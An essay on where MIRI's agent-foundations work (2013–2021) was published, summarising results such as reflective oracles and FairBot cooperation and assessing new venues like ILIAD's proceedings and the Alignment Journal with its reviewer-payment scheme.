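MIRI keeps a public list of its publications, with the outlet for each. The table below covers theoretical work listed under 2013 to 2021 on how an agent should reason, choose, cooperate, trust its successors, accept correction, or acquire and keep its goals. It excludes forecasting, ethics, history, strategy, bibliographies, tutorials and plans for aligning machine-learning systems. Multiple versions of a work count once, under the earliest year MIRI lists for any of them and the highest outlet in the table that any of them reached. Logical induction, for example, counts as a smaller-conference paper because a short version appeared at TARK.

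| Highest outlet reached | 2013–14 | 2015–16 | 2017–21 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Main AI conference | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Smaller conference | 1 | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| Workshop | 2 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| Book chapter | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Preprint or report only | 18 | 5 | 8 | 31 |
| Total | 22 | 20 | 12 | 54 |

The main AI conferences here are NeurIPS and the far smaller but well-established Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI). Four of the eight papers at smaller conferences were in a conference series on artificial general intelligence. MIRI lists one of the three journal papers, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, as forthcoming. Four papers about how a machine could learn what people value are borderline. Without them the total would be 50, and 31 would still be preprints or reports.

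More than half of the work never got past that stage, which seems to support the argument, but the share varied a lot over time. In 2013 and 2014 nearly everything stayed in-house, including several pieces that MIRI labelled as drafts, working papers or brief technical notes. Of the 20 works listed for 2015 and 2016, 15 reached a journal, conference or workshop. From 2017 on, only 4 of 12 did. The venues were much the same throughout, so the changes probably came from the work itself or from how hard people tried to place it.

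Some of MIRI's best-known results also appeared at academic venues. An older MIRI research page, *Aligning advanced AI with human interests*, featured six papers on agent design and value learning. Two were preprints (the full version of *Logical Induction*, and *Functional Decision Theory*), two had appeared at conferences, and two had appeared at workshops.

The list doesn't record rejections, which is a serious limitation because a paper that a journal turned down looks the same as one that nobody submitted.

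### Games without special players

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) pointed out in *Reflective Oracles* that players in the real world are no more special than rocks or clouds, although the description of a game always lists them as if they were a special kind of object. They wanted a theory in which an agent's opponents are part of its environment.

Their example of the difficulty is Matching Pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are computer programs that have read each other's code. If each could predict the other perfectly, no pair of choices would be possible, because one player would always want to switch. If each runs the other's code to predict its choice, both run forever. Standard game theory avoids these problems by letting players randomise, but it does not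 derive the randomness from players who are ordinary parts of a computable world.

A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with a probability above *p*?", even about programs that query the same oracle. It must answer correctly unless the probability is exactly *p*, in which case it may answer at random. This exception prevents a contradiction when a program asks which of the two outputs it will probably give, and then gives the other one. The oracle can give each answer half the time, which is consistent because the program then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half.

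In Matching Pennies, each player can ask the oracle which choice pays more. If the second player chose heads 60% of the time, the first player would win 60 cents on average with heads and 40 cents with tails, so the oracle would always have to recommend heads. But the second player should always play tails against an opponent who always plays heads, which contradicts the 60%. The only consistent possibility is that both choose heads half the time.

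Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. They also proved that every Nash equilibrium of a game has a reflective oracle that leads the players to it.

A short version of the paper appeared in 2015 at LORI, a conference on logic, rationality and interaction. That year's call for papers invited formal approaches to agency, cooperation, games and decision making, and described logic as interdisciplinary. The paper fit that description closely. Its main contribution was the new concept, and its theorems showed that the concept was coherent and recovered something game theorists already accepted.

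### A problem from 1993

The following year the same idea appeared at UAI, as the answer to a question from economics. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who meet repeatedly and learn about each other by updating their beliefs. If each player starts by giving some probability, however small, to the strategies the others are really using, their play ends up close to a Nash equilibrium. That small probability is the "grain of truth". It is hard to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best response to a player's beliefs about the class.

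A small class of strategies can include the best response for a player who expects the opponent to choose from the same class. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose that every available strategy cooperates until some chosen round, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. A player who expects this does best to cooperate until the opponent seems likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect forever, which is another strategy in the class. This can fail if the class also includes "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move. As MIRI explained when it announced the result, a player who thinks the opponent probably always defects, but might be playing tit for tat, may do best to defect until the opponent cooperates and only then start playing tit for tat. This strategy is not in the class, and adding it would require adding others.

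Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, used reflective oracles to stop this regress. Their class of strategies contains every strategy a computer can follow and the best responses to beliefs about the class. They also considered players who don't know the rules of the game. Such a player might never try an action that seems risky, and so never discover that it is safe. Thompson sampling prevents this because the player repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and colleagues proved that players who do this come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium.

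UAI's reviewers had several reasons to like the paper. UAI's *Reviewing Criteria* (2014) called novelty "arguably the single most important criterion", and in 2016 UAI asked reviewers to score novelty, technical quality, significance and writing. The problem was more than twenty years old and had produced several impossibility results, so MIRI did not have to persuade anyone that it mattered. UAI's *Program Overview* (2016) lists the paper among the poster spotlights, along with *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong. Jan Leike and others won the best student paper award for a theorem about a single agent using Thompson sampling, and the result about games depends on that theorem.

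The problem was still open after UAI accepted the paper. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), who include Leike and Taylor, returned to it in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They write that the conference paper had concentrated on Thompson sampling and so had not fully formulated, or proved, a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem about players who simply maximise their expected payoff. They provide that solution. UAI's reviewers had accepted a title that overstated the paper's result, but the paper was exact enough for Wyeth and colleagues to find the gap and fill it nine years later.

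Leike also devoted a chapter of his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), to the result. He noted there that two such players need not learn to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because always defecting is also an equilibrium.

### Programs that read each other's code

The best example of a small, surprising idea that was published in a good journal comes from Critch (2016), *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, which considers programs that can read each other's code before playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. A program could be written to cooperate only with exact copies of itself, so that its opponent would do well to be a copy. But this arrangement is fragile, because adding a comment to one copy's code would make both programs defect.

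Critch's alternative, FairBot, searches for a proof of at most *k* characters that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Critch had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, without hints, what happens when FairBot plays FairBot, and all of them got it wrong at first. The intuitive answer is that both searches fail, because each FairBot seems to be waiting for the other to go first.

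The two programs cooperate. If there were a short enough proof that they cooperate, both would find it and cooperate, so the proof would make its own conclusion true. Löb's theorem, which also explains why the proof-searching program takes the five-dollar bill, then implies that a proof that they cooperate exists. The original theorem doesn't limit the proof's length, though, and FairBot stops searching after *k* characters. Critch proved a version that limits proof length, which shows that the proof fits if *k* is large enough. The result covers any two programs that follow a similar rule, whatever language they are written in.

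*The Journal of Symbolic Logic* published Critch's paper in 2019, more than three years after the preprint. Logicians could see what was new about a bounded version of Löb's 1955 theorem without an opinion on AI. Critch also made the broader claim that classical game theory and causal decision theory are inadequate for programs that reason about each other's code. A logic journal was a good place to check the theorem, but it was less obviously suited to debating that claim.

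Research on cooperation between programs had an academic home before MIRI's researchers took it up. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) cites an economist's 1984 paper and a 1988 article in *Theory and Decision*, a journal that has also published more recent work on the subject.

University groups, such as Vincent Conitzer's at Carnegie Mellon, regularly publish related work. In 2021, he and his student Caspar Oesterheld, who worked with Demski on the 2023 TARK paper, published *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* in *The Philosophical Quarterly*. The paper criticises causal decision theory with a puzzle very much like those MIRI studies. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. She has put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take, and she is right 75% of the time. At least one box must contain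 $3, so a causal decision theorist always thinks some box has at least an even chance of holding it. That makes the box worth at least $1.50 to him, so he buys it. But the box he chooses contains money only a quarter of the time, so he loses 25 cents on average.

The last premise is false as stated, because several small venues suited this work well. TARK's 2015 call listed bounded rationality and resource-bounded reasoning among its topics. LOFT, a conference held every two years on the logical foundations of game and decision theory, had a stated preference in 2024 for papers that bring together the problems of several fields.

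However, every success described here centres on a theorem or an exact worked-out case. LOFT does not consider submissions longer than ten pages, so *Embedded Agency* would be much too long for it, even if the organisers were open to a paper that only arranges problems. The premise therefore holds in a weaker form. Researchers with a new concept but no theorem had hardly anywhere to go outside philosophy, though those with both had several places.

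### What a paper costs and what it brings

Alignment researchers have had a "publish or perish" debate. Those in favour of papers argued that publication mostly benefits other people, so individual researchers do too little of it. They thought peer reviewers would quickly find serious faults in some forum posts, either because the writers had unknowingly repeated existing work or because they hadn't thought their ideas through. People early in their careers, especially those without a doctorate, need a record that strangers can assess. Some have never written a paper, so they can't judge the trade-off well. Outsiders complained that the community talked mainly to itself and wasted time reinventing things.

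The most detailed reply came from a researcher who had worked on alignment full time for two years, largely on what neuroscience implies for it, and had written no peer-reviewed papers about it. The researcher wrote posts in language neuroscientists would understand, emailed the scientists whose work the posts discussed, and was confident that this had introduced the ideas to far more neuroscientists than spending the same time on journal articles would have. For some projects, aiming at a machine-learning conference could cut the amount of research and useful discussion by half or more, and the loss would be greatest if it changed which problem people chose. Posts also take much less time, and anyone who wants something citable can put up a preprint.

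The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. One defender of papers agreed that people should start with preprints, and suggested submitting them to a journal to get comments and deciding later whether to finish the process.

Both were partly right about agent foundations. Papers on this subject need the most reshaping for machine-learning conferences, so the estimate of halved output is plausible there, but it's much less plausible for the smaller venues. According to MIRI's *Revisions*, one paper on logical uncertainty came out as a report in October 2015, and MIRI had an edited version ready for a conference by June 2016. A report on value learning needed similar editing for a workshop. *Cheating Death in Damascus* took longer, from March 2017 to November 2019, to get from its workshop version to its final form, which is a long time for researchers who think they have little of it.

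Papers also attract criticism that forum posts can miss. The reviewer who found the gap in *Asymptotic Convergence* knew nine other works on learning with delays, and MIRI probably would not have got feedback that well informed from a comment section.

The other worry is that authors change the problem to please reviewers. Garrabrant has said that MIRI's process for turning ideas into papers always favoured work that looked more like AI. As far as he could remember, *Embedded Agency* did not mention AI until the editing began. But *Embedded Agency* first appeared on a forum and was not written to satisfy conference reviewers. He thought the bias had shrunk as agent foundations gained stable funding and AI alignment depended less on it. This suggests the pressure came at least partly from having to justify the research to donors and to people worried about AI, a need that publishing on a forum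 doesn't remove.

The main question in work on reflective oracles changed between LORI and UAI, from why players should be special to whether they settle into an equilibrium. The concept remained intact, and researchers at Google later built on it.

### Secrecy, effort and quality

A simpler explanation for why so many papers stayed on MIRI's website is that the work may have been too weak or too unclear. Open Philanthropy's reviewers and Schwarz showed that some of it had faults any good referee would have objected to, and Soares conceded many of them. This can't be the full explanation, because UAI, *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* and *The Journal of Philosophy* accepted some papers, but those may have been the strongest.

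Another possible explanation is MIRI's policy, announced in November 2018, of keeping most new results inside the institute unless somebody decided to release them. Soares said that explaining half-finished ideas to outsiders took time and that few outsiders were asking for them. He also said researchers reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where they did not have to consider whether each idea was safe to share.

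The most unusual reason was that a better understanding of how to aim AI might also make AI more powerful. Soares thought MIRI should spread its insights as widely as possible if they turned out to be like interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower bound. This guarantees that rounding errors stay within known limits but makes nothing run faster. The insights might instead be like probability theory, which researchers needed to discover machine learning, even though one can run an image classifier without thinking much about it. Insights of that sort could speed up the development of the systems MIRI was afraid of, and Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance which sort one had.

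Soares expected substantial drawbacks, including more difficulty recruiting, raising money and getting useful criticism. Commenters on Bensinger's link to the announcement added others. Ben Pace thought secrecy was a very bad way to build a field, though sensible for a group focused entirely on research. Alexander Turner, who was planning a dissertation on agents with limited impact, did not want to duplicate insights that MIRI had kept private. Donald Hobson pointed out that future recruits learn the subject from whatever is public, and that the keenest would read even rough notes.

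Secrecy doesn't explain the table, however. All 31 works in its largest row are public, so a wish to keep ideas private can't be why nobody later placed them in a journal. The number of placed papers had also begun to fall in 2017, before the announcement. The policy may well have kept other papers from being written, but nobody outside MIRI can count those.

Lack of effort better explains the later years. In the same announcement, Soares said he was not putting much time into writing papers, and MIRI was encouraging its researchers to make exposition a secondary priority. He also said that he had solved the original version of one of the agenda's problems, about how an agent can trust its successors, and that a paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually". MIRI also described the paper as forthcoming, but its publication list, which now runs to 2025, does not include it. A solution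 to this problem, which MIRI had posed and at least one proof specialist had shown interest in, would have been a strong candidate for a logic venue.

But some people did try to publish in journals. Yudkowsky and Soares went through a round of revisions with a journal before it rejected their paper, and Armstrong sent his to seven journals.

### Who could have reviewed it

The remaining explanation is a shortage of qualified reviewers. Open Philanthropy was willing to go to great trouble, but could find only one external reviewer for the paper on self-replacing software. Armstrong's referees disagreed about which parts of his paper were badly explained, as one would expect if they were working outside their own subject. Garrabrant estimated that MIRI averaged about four publicly visible agent-foundations researchers over a decade. They often wrote papers together, so NeurIPS's conflict rules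 would have barred them from reviewing one another's work.

The complaint about missing reviewers is partly the same as the complaint about having no home, since a venue without competent reviewers isn't a home for the work. But a lack of reviewers can be fixed by recruiting them, while fixing the wrong criteria means starting a new venue or changing an old one.

*What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, a 2023 dialogue, is mostly about recruiting. One participant suggested reversing MATS, a programme in which senior alignment researchers train junior ones. A junior person who had read widely about alignment would assist an established academic in, say, information theory or complexity science, and the two would look for a connection between their subjects. The assistant could warn the academic about mistakes that are obvious to anyone who has spent time on alignment forums, such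 as assuming that a trained system's goal must be whatever its trainers rewarded.

Another speaker observed that academics will only take up a problem if they believe it is tractable and interesting, and above all that their own methods might work on it. Offering money does not win them over. The speakers knew of no good introduction that made a common-sense case for research on agency and looked respectable enough for an academic to base a project on. Many years of forum posts have not filled this gap.

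They were also wary of what an ordinary academic field might become. One had seen newcomers get absorbed in the puzzles of agency and lose sight of AI risk. Another guessed that at least 90% of academic work in science and engineering is predictably irrelevant or otherwise bad. He or she wanted people who cared about alignment, believed in the value of theory and took modern AI seriously. Those criteria would exclude many of the logicians and game theorists best able to check a proof.

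Two readers of the dialogue wanted the research to be less closely tied to particular alignment problems. One compared it to climate science. Most climate scientists probably want to limit the harm from climate change, but their journals don't require papers on how the climate works to offer a way to reduce it. This reader thought agent foundations should likewise study agents as a subject in its own right, while staying in close contact with alignment research. The other reader thought it was risky to focus too much on practical goals before anyone knew the right concepts, and cited Faraday, Darwin and Claude Shannon, whose open-ended curiosity had helped make later theories possible.

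The climate comparison seems right, at least for publishing. Reviewers at TARK or *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* never had to believe in AI risk, which is largely why those venues worked for this research.

### What evidence would settle it

MIRI could answer much of the question by publishing a record of its submissions with the referees' reports. If most of the 31 unplaced works were never submitted to any venue, lack of effort is the main explanation. If referees found errors or couldn't tell what a paper was claiming, the work or the writing was at fault. If the reports disagreed about what a paper said, that would suggest it went to the wrong reviewers. If deconfusion had no home, the reports should show referees who understood a paper and found it correct and clear, but still rejected it because a better concept wasn't enough for publication.

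There are a few hints of that last kind. Some of Armstrong's referees still wanted his paper to establish which probability was right, although it was meant to replace that question. But he had not cited the work that might have persuaded them, so even this case is ambiguous.

A better approach would be an experiment in which someone with a good publication record rewrites a paper that never found a venue, keeping its main idea, and submits it anonymously to a suitable small venue. Elliott Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* comes close, since it addresses nearly the same question as *Corrigibility* and appeared in a philosophy journal. But it had new theorems as well as better presentation, so although its publication shows that philosophers will accept the problem, it doesn't show that they would have accepted the earlier paper.

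The most informative test would be to submit a work without a theorem to a journal. *Embedded Agency* is the obvious choice, if it were shortened and revised to respond to philosophers who have written about agency. MIRI's lists don't show whether Demski and Garrabrant ever submitted it to a journal, so the best example of research without an academic home may never have been rejected.

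## What a suitable venue would require

A suitable venue for deconfusion research would accept papers for making a question clearer, and its reviewers would be able to recognize and reject those that only appear to do so. It would also publish open problems and instructive failures and make decisions quickly, and universities would count its papers when hiring. Existing venues meet some of these conditions. COLT publishes open problems, the Alignment Forum is fast, and papers in philosophy journals help academic careers. Meeting all the conditions at once is harder because several of them conflict.

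### The conditions and the reasons for them

Editors need to ask for something a sceptical reader can check, such as a claim precise enough to be shown wrong. Asking reviewers whether a paper made them less confused isn't enough, because a confident false theory can do that too. *Corrigibility* would do well because its argument can be checked. A reader who doubts that an indifferent agent would build an arm to press its own shutdown button can redo the calculation. An essay claiming that agency is more mysterious than people think would fail because the claim is too vague to check.

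The reviewers also need to know both the problem and the older research that bears on it. The reviewer who found the gap in *Asymptotic Convergence* didn't see why the textbook algorithm would fail there. Someone from MIRI's circle would have seen why at once but might well have missed the gap. Few people know both, so an editor will usually have to recruit one reviewer for each. Recruiting reviewers is hard work even in large fields. The Alignment Journal, a new journal for AI alignment research, cites a 2016 survey in which 75% of editors said that finding willing reviewers was the hardest part of their job.

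Published failures save newcomers time, since someone at a distant university is unlikely to hear about failures that insiders discuss only among themselves. Open problems deserve space because stating one precisely can take longer than proving the first theorem about it. Researchers who get no credit for the statement have a reason to withhold it until they have the theorem.

Publication speed matters because many alignment researchers expect very capable AI within a few years. They can get comments on a forum post the same day, so a slow journal would receive mainly papers that nobody needed to read soon.

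Academic recognition matters most to the people who have been hardest to attract to agent foundations. A logician who spends six months on how a machine can trust its successor needs a publication that a promotion committee will accept. At a minimum, the journal needs a registered serial number and must give each paper a permanent version of record with a DOI (a stable identifier). It also needs a reputation, which takes years to build.

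### Where the conditions conflict

Publishing speculative work makes a new venue less credible. People are most confused at the start of an inquiry, so an author's early ideas may be unclear, and no referee can vouch for them. Outsiders will judge the venue by its weakest papers, and some academics already regard alignment research as sloppy and ignorant of earlier work. But if the editors require a theorem for every idea, they will mostly publish papers that TARK or a logic journal would have accepted anyway.

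Faster review leaves less time for revision. Schwarz thought that a few more rounds of revision might have made the paper on functional decision theory publishable, and conceptual papers probably need more rounds than most because so much of the work is in the wording. Reviewers who are both expert and independent are hard to find, since the people who understand a paper best have often written something with its author. Archival publication counts for more, but it also prevents the author from submitting the paper to a more famous journal afterwards, which is a lot to give up for a journal without a reputation.

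### The Proceedings of ILIAD

ILIAD, the organisation behind the small conference at Carnegie Mellon, held its first conference on the mathematics of alignment in 2024, with about 120 attendees. Its organisers believed that abstract and long-term alignment research had no suitable academic journal or conference. They had noticed that several fields, including game theory and cybernetics, benefited from an early conference followed by a journal, so they decided to publish proceedings as a trial.

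The first issue contained nine workshop papers and took more than eight months, which ILIAD called "silly". The organisers asked everyone who submitted a paper to review two others, assigned at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. The organisers also struggled to apply a consistent standard, and the proceedings were nobody's main job. Their main doubt had been whether enough people would submit papers, and enough did. They were also satisfied with the quality, although randomly assigned reviewers are not a strong check on it.

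Inexperience and other duties seem to explain most of the delay, so the first issue doesn't show that careful review of this research has to be slow. Assigning reviewers at random was the worse mistake, because the main advantage of a specialist venue is that its editors know who understands what, and the organisers didn't use that knowledge.

They changed most of this for the second issue, which accompanied a conference called ODYSSEY in August 2025. They aimed to finish within two months and planned to post submissions publicly, so that anyone could send in an unsolicited review. They offered about $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one, whether it was favourable or not. For each accepted paper, one reviewer could earn another $100 by writing a "reviewer abstract", a public summary of the paper with its strengths and caveats. With an average of 2.5 reviews at $300 each,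 the cost came to

2.5 × $300 + $100 = $850 a paper

Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slow to answer the authors' replies after the conference. The organisers considered tying payment to the whole exchange, though they couldn't separate the effect of money from that of the conference deadline. By April 2026 they had not yet sent the payments or asked the reviewers about them, so ODYSSEY had tested only the effect of promising payment.

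The organisers were unusually relaxed about what counted as a contribution. When a reader asked whether they would take a taxonomy of how different fields define an agent, they said they would love to see one. They judged a paper by whether at least a few researchers would find it significantly more useful than anything already written, not by whether it was novel enough to deserve publication. They were also willing to review a worthwhile paper imperfectly if nobody else would review it at all, because reviewers can say what they are unsure about in a reviewer abstract.

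ODYSSEY's proceedings weren't archival, so submitting a paper carried little risk, but publication would do little for anyone's career.

### A review that credits clarification

Abram Demski's *Communication & Trust*, one of the ODYSSEY papers, concerns reflective consistency, a test Yudkowsky suggested for decision theories. A theory passes, roughly, if an agent that follows it would choose to keep following it. An agent whose theory fails has a reason to rewrite itself. Earlier proofs that updateless decision theory passes relied on strong assumptions, and Demski wanted a better result.

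An agent might rewrite itself because it doesn't trust its later self to carry out a plan. Suppose it decides in the morning what to do in the evening, but by then it will have seen something that makes the plan look unattractive. It could alter its own code to force the choice. But if it can leave itself a message and expects to follow the advice, it gains nothing by altering the code. Demski uses this kind of communication between an agent at different times as a "release valve" for the pressure to self-modify.

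He proves that in certain problems an updateless agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, as long as it believes it will follow its own advice. He also gives conditions under which holding this belief makes it true.

The problems must be "fair", meaning they punish an agent only for its pattern of decisions. Demski defines fairness more precisely than Yudkowsky and Soares did. He divides the world into the agent's interior, its boundary and its environment, and sets out conditions that a fair problem must satisfy, including that the agent can communicate with itself in certain ways.

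The philosopher Daniel Herrmann wrote the reviewer abstract, which the Alignment Journal later reprinted as a model. Herrmann thought the definition of fairness was perhaps more significant than the theorems. Most methods of comparing decision theories assume an answer to the question in dispute, and if theorists could agree on which problems are fair, they might make progress. He warned that the formalism is dense, the assumptions are strong, and anyone hoping for new mathematics may find the proofs "anticlimactic". He described the contribution as "conceptual clarification through formalization rather than surprising theorems".

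He also explained where the framework is biased. Demski makes no distinction between two copies of an agent that see different colours and a single agent that might see either. This suits updateless and functional decision theory much better than theories in which agents update on what they see, so the framework can't do much to settle the argument between the two sides. Demski had been open about designing it to prove results about updateless agents.

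A theory conference would probably have marked the same paper down for its easy proofs, and readers would never have learned why. Herrmann says that the proofs are not the point, credits the definition, and explains what a causal decision theorist should be suspicious of. ODYSSEY encouraged this by instructing reviewers to describe a deficiency instead of calling something weak, and to give the reasons behind a judgement so that readers could form their own.

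Reviewers could also be frank about well-known authors. In another of the reprinted abstracts, an anonymous reviewer described the main result of a paper by John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson as "a fairly straightforward extension of known results", though a useful one. The organisers had expected authors and reviewers to quarrel over the abstracts, but saw very few disputes. However, the organisers chose these examples, and authors have some power over the text. Under the Alignment Journal's plans, an author who can't get a sentence changed may withdraw the paper, which gives editors a reason to look for milder wording. Rejected papers get no such abstract, so outsiders still won't learn why they were rejected.

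### The Alignment Journal opens

The Alignment Journal, a sister project of ILIAD, is the most serious attempt so far to meet all the conditions. Its managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, chose a journal over a conference so that they could publish all year and draw reviewers from neighbouring disciplines, instead of relying on whoever had submitted a paper that season. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) gave a similar reason for abandoning its single annual deadline in October 2026, explaining that editors who have to assign all the reviewers at once end up choosing people who are available over people who know the topic.

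Eight senior editors make the Alignment Journal's scholarly decisions, usually recruiting another editor to handle each paper. The senior editors include Vanessa Kosoy, the philosopher Seth Lazar, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford. The journal also lists seven advisers, among them Aaronson, Paul Christiano, Vincent Conitzer, Marcus Hutter and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave some support, and NTT Research contributed in kind. A nonprofit called Principles of Intelligence holds the money until the journal can become independent.

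In the summer of 2026 the Alignment Journal set out three main criteria for accepting a paper:

- **Correctness.** The claims must be worthy of belief, and serious caveats must be prominent, in the abstract if necessary.
- **Insight.** The paper must advance a principled understanding of intelligent systems. A better benchmark score isn't enough, and a good synthesis of known results may qualify without being new in the strict sense.
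- **Value.** The paper should be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now.

The editors want claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. Their examples include theorems, formal frameworks and "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". The topics they especially welcome include decision theory, game theory and agent foundations.

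The editors reject without review any paper that plainly fails the criteria. Common cases are benchmark papers, tests of model capabilities that add nothing to theory, and training methods judged mainly by performance. They also reject surveys that lack deep synthesis, and agenda or position essays that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution. These last two cases matter more for deconfusion.

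*The Alignment Journal* at first invited selected authors and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in the journal on 22 October that submissions were open. The home page then showed four papers under review and none published, with three of the nine reviewer places filled. It was too early to judge how well the journal works, but the listing gives an idea of what people submit.

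Three of the four papers contain theorems about idealised agents. Richens and his colleagues showed that a capable general agent must contain a model of its world, and one paper extends this result to agents that act partly at random and can't see everything. Another is about when people can safely let a panel of AI systems approve an agent's actions, even if no member of the panel shares their goals. Suppose that someone values apples and oranges equally, and that one reviewer cares only about apples and the other only about oranges. The first might approve a plan that gains one apple and loses five oranges, and the second might approve the reverse. If both must agree that a plan leaves them better off, the person can't lose apples or oranges, and so can't end up worse off. The paper gives the general condition for this to work when a plan can pass despite a given number of objections.

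The fourth is an "anti-literature review" that focuses on the limitations of published methods for controlling a superintelligent AI, including shutdown buttons. Papers appear on the page only after an editor has sent them to review, so the rule against shallow surveys evidently allows a survey with an argument.

### Which products of deconfusion would it take?

The published criteria suggest how the journal might treat different kinds of deconfusion work, although its editors have yet to set any precedents.

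| Kind of work | Example | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A formalisation that fails for a clear reason | Utility indifference | Explicitly invited |
| A definition with easy theorems | *Corrigibility* | Eligible, but the workshop paper would need substantial new material |
| A vocabulary without theorems | *Risks from Learned Optimization* | Eligible if its arguments are precise enough to be wrong |
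| A precisely stated open problem | How much an agent should spend on staying stoppable | Not mentioned; it would have to qualify as a framework or an argument |
| A map of a field's open problems | *Embedded Agency* | Depends on whether editors see an agenda or a conceptual contribution |
| Speculative philosophy | An essay on what it is to have a value | Unlikely for now |

The Alignment Journal asks for impossibility theorems, refutations of published results, and "formalization attempts that failed for an articulable reason". This invitation is broader than the one from NeurIPS, which asks that a negative result contradict a popular belief. Utility indifference was probably too obscure in 2015 for its failure to meet the NeurIPS rule, but the few people working on shutdown would certainly have wanted to know that it failed, which is all the value criterion requires.

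The value criterion could also exclude some good work. The editors say it isn't enough that a paper might be useful to someone someday, and they send such papers to preprint servers and to journals that check only correctness. A foundational result whose use nobody can yet see might therefore have to go to TMLR or a logic journal.

Papers must also substantively advance the understanding of AI. Much of agent foundations concerns agents in general, so an author might be tempted to recast a puzzle about choice as a paper about AI systems. Garrabrant had noticed a similar pressure at MIRI. When the organisers first announced the journal, one reader questioned the word "alignment" because a lot of foundational research isn't about giving AI the right values.

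Another reader asked whether the journal would take very speculative philosophy, including work that wasn't yet clear to its own author. An organiser answered that the journal could review only subjects for which it had a good editor, and that "even a slight perception of softness" could hurt it early on. The organiser was less worried about areas such as formal logic, where standards are fairly objective, but added that there was no point in starting a journal that excluded the work that matters. The reader conceded that the essays in question probably couldn't appear in a journal as they stood.

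That caution seems sensible for a new journal, and it has since eased a little. The board now includes a philosopher, and the journal welcomes work on moral philosophy. Still, the exchange shows the limit of how much the journal can help with deconfusion. It can publish work on a confused question once somebody has clarified the question, or has tried and failed in a way that can be explained. Researchers who are still working out what they mean will still need forums, where they are penalized less for being unclear.

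The journal requires submissions to be on a recognised preprint server already, but the editors make an exception for kinds of paper that the appropriate server doesn't allow. This exception might help with conceptual papers, which could otherwise be ineligible because arXiv accepts position papers only after they have been reviewed.

### What a careful review is worth

In April 2026 the managing editors proposed a formula for paying reviewers. The Alignment Journal would pay $100 plus $20 a page, excluding appendices, and double this for an excellent review. A reviewer would earn another $100 for each week by which the review beat a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the reviewer abstract. For a 20-page paper, the basic fee is

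$100 + 20 × $20 = $500

A review of ordinary quality that arrived after three weeks would earn

$500 + $100 = $600

An excellent one that arrived after two weeks, from the reviewer who also wrote the abstract, would earn

2 × $500 + 2 × $100 + $300 = $1,500

Under this formula, a reviewer who takes an extra week to turn an ordinary review of that paper into an excellent one loses $100 and gains $500. The proposal therefore rewards care much more than speed, provided the editors can recognise an excellent review. But if checking the paper properly takes 20 hours, $600 comes to $30 an hour, which would tempt few experts unless they already wanted to read the paper.

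Paying reviewers by the page gives budget-conscious editors a reason to prefer short papers. A 100-page paper would cost $2,100 for each ordinary review, before any bonus for speed. The managing editors argued that longer papers take longer to read, and said they might cap the number of pages they pay for. But patient explanation takes space, and much of the best-known deconfusion work is long.

They expected to spend about $3,000 a paper on reviews, while they estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. But the journal also has to pay for reviews of papers it rejects. If it spent $3,000 on every paper it reviewed and accepted a third of them, it would spend $9,000 on reviews for each paper it published.

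Payment could also do harm. Reviewers may resent an editor's opinion of their work or suspect that favourable reviews earn more, and editors may be generous to friends. The managing editors worried that other academics would see the scheme as another way for researchers to take philanthropic money. Some people can't accept payment, including most people at government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and some foreign students. They can direct the fee to a charity, but that is a weaker incentive. The managing editors called the scheme an experiment that they would change or scrap if it had bad effects. When the journal opened, it still advertised paid reviews, with a bonus for early ones.

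The Unjournal, a nonprofit founded in 2023 that pays experts to evaluate research in public, has completed more than 55 sets of evaluations. Experts will evidently do this work for money. The Unjournal does not publish the papers it evaluates, so authors can still submit them to a journal. Agent-foundations researchers could copy this approach cheaply to get expert criticism, though it would do less for those who need a publication.

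### Insiders, donors and machines

A journal run by people from the alignment community could end up with friends approving one another's papers. The value criterion does little to prevent this, since a paper need only be the best thing to read for "at least some" alignment researchers, and a few enthusiasts would be enough to meet that standard. Letting people nominate themselves as reviewers may make this worse, because volunteers tend to like the subject already.

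The composition of the board is a better safeguard. Most of the senior editors built their reputations outside agent foundations, and several have posts at universities where colleagues would notice a low standard. Editors will normally invite at most one reviewer the author suggested, and the journal names the reviewers of accepted papers by default. It also announces papers when they go out for review, so outsiders will be able to infer which papers were rejected, something they could never do from MIRI's publication list.

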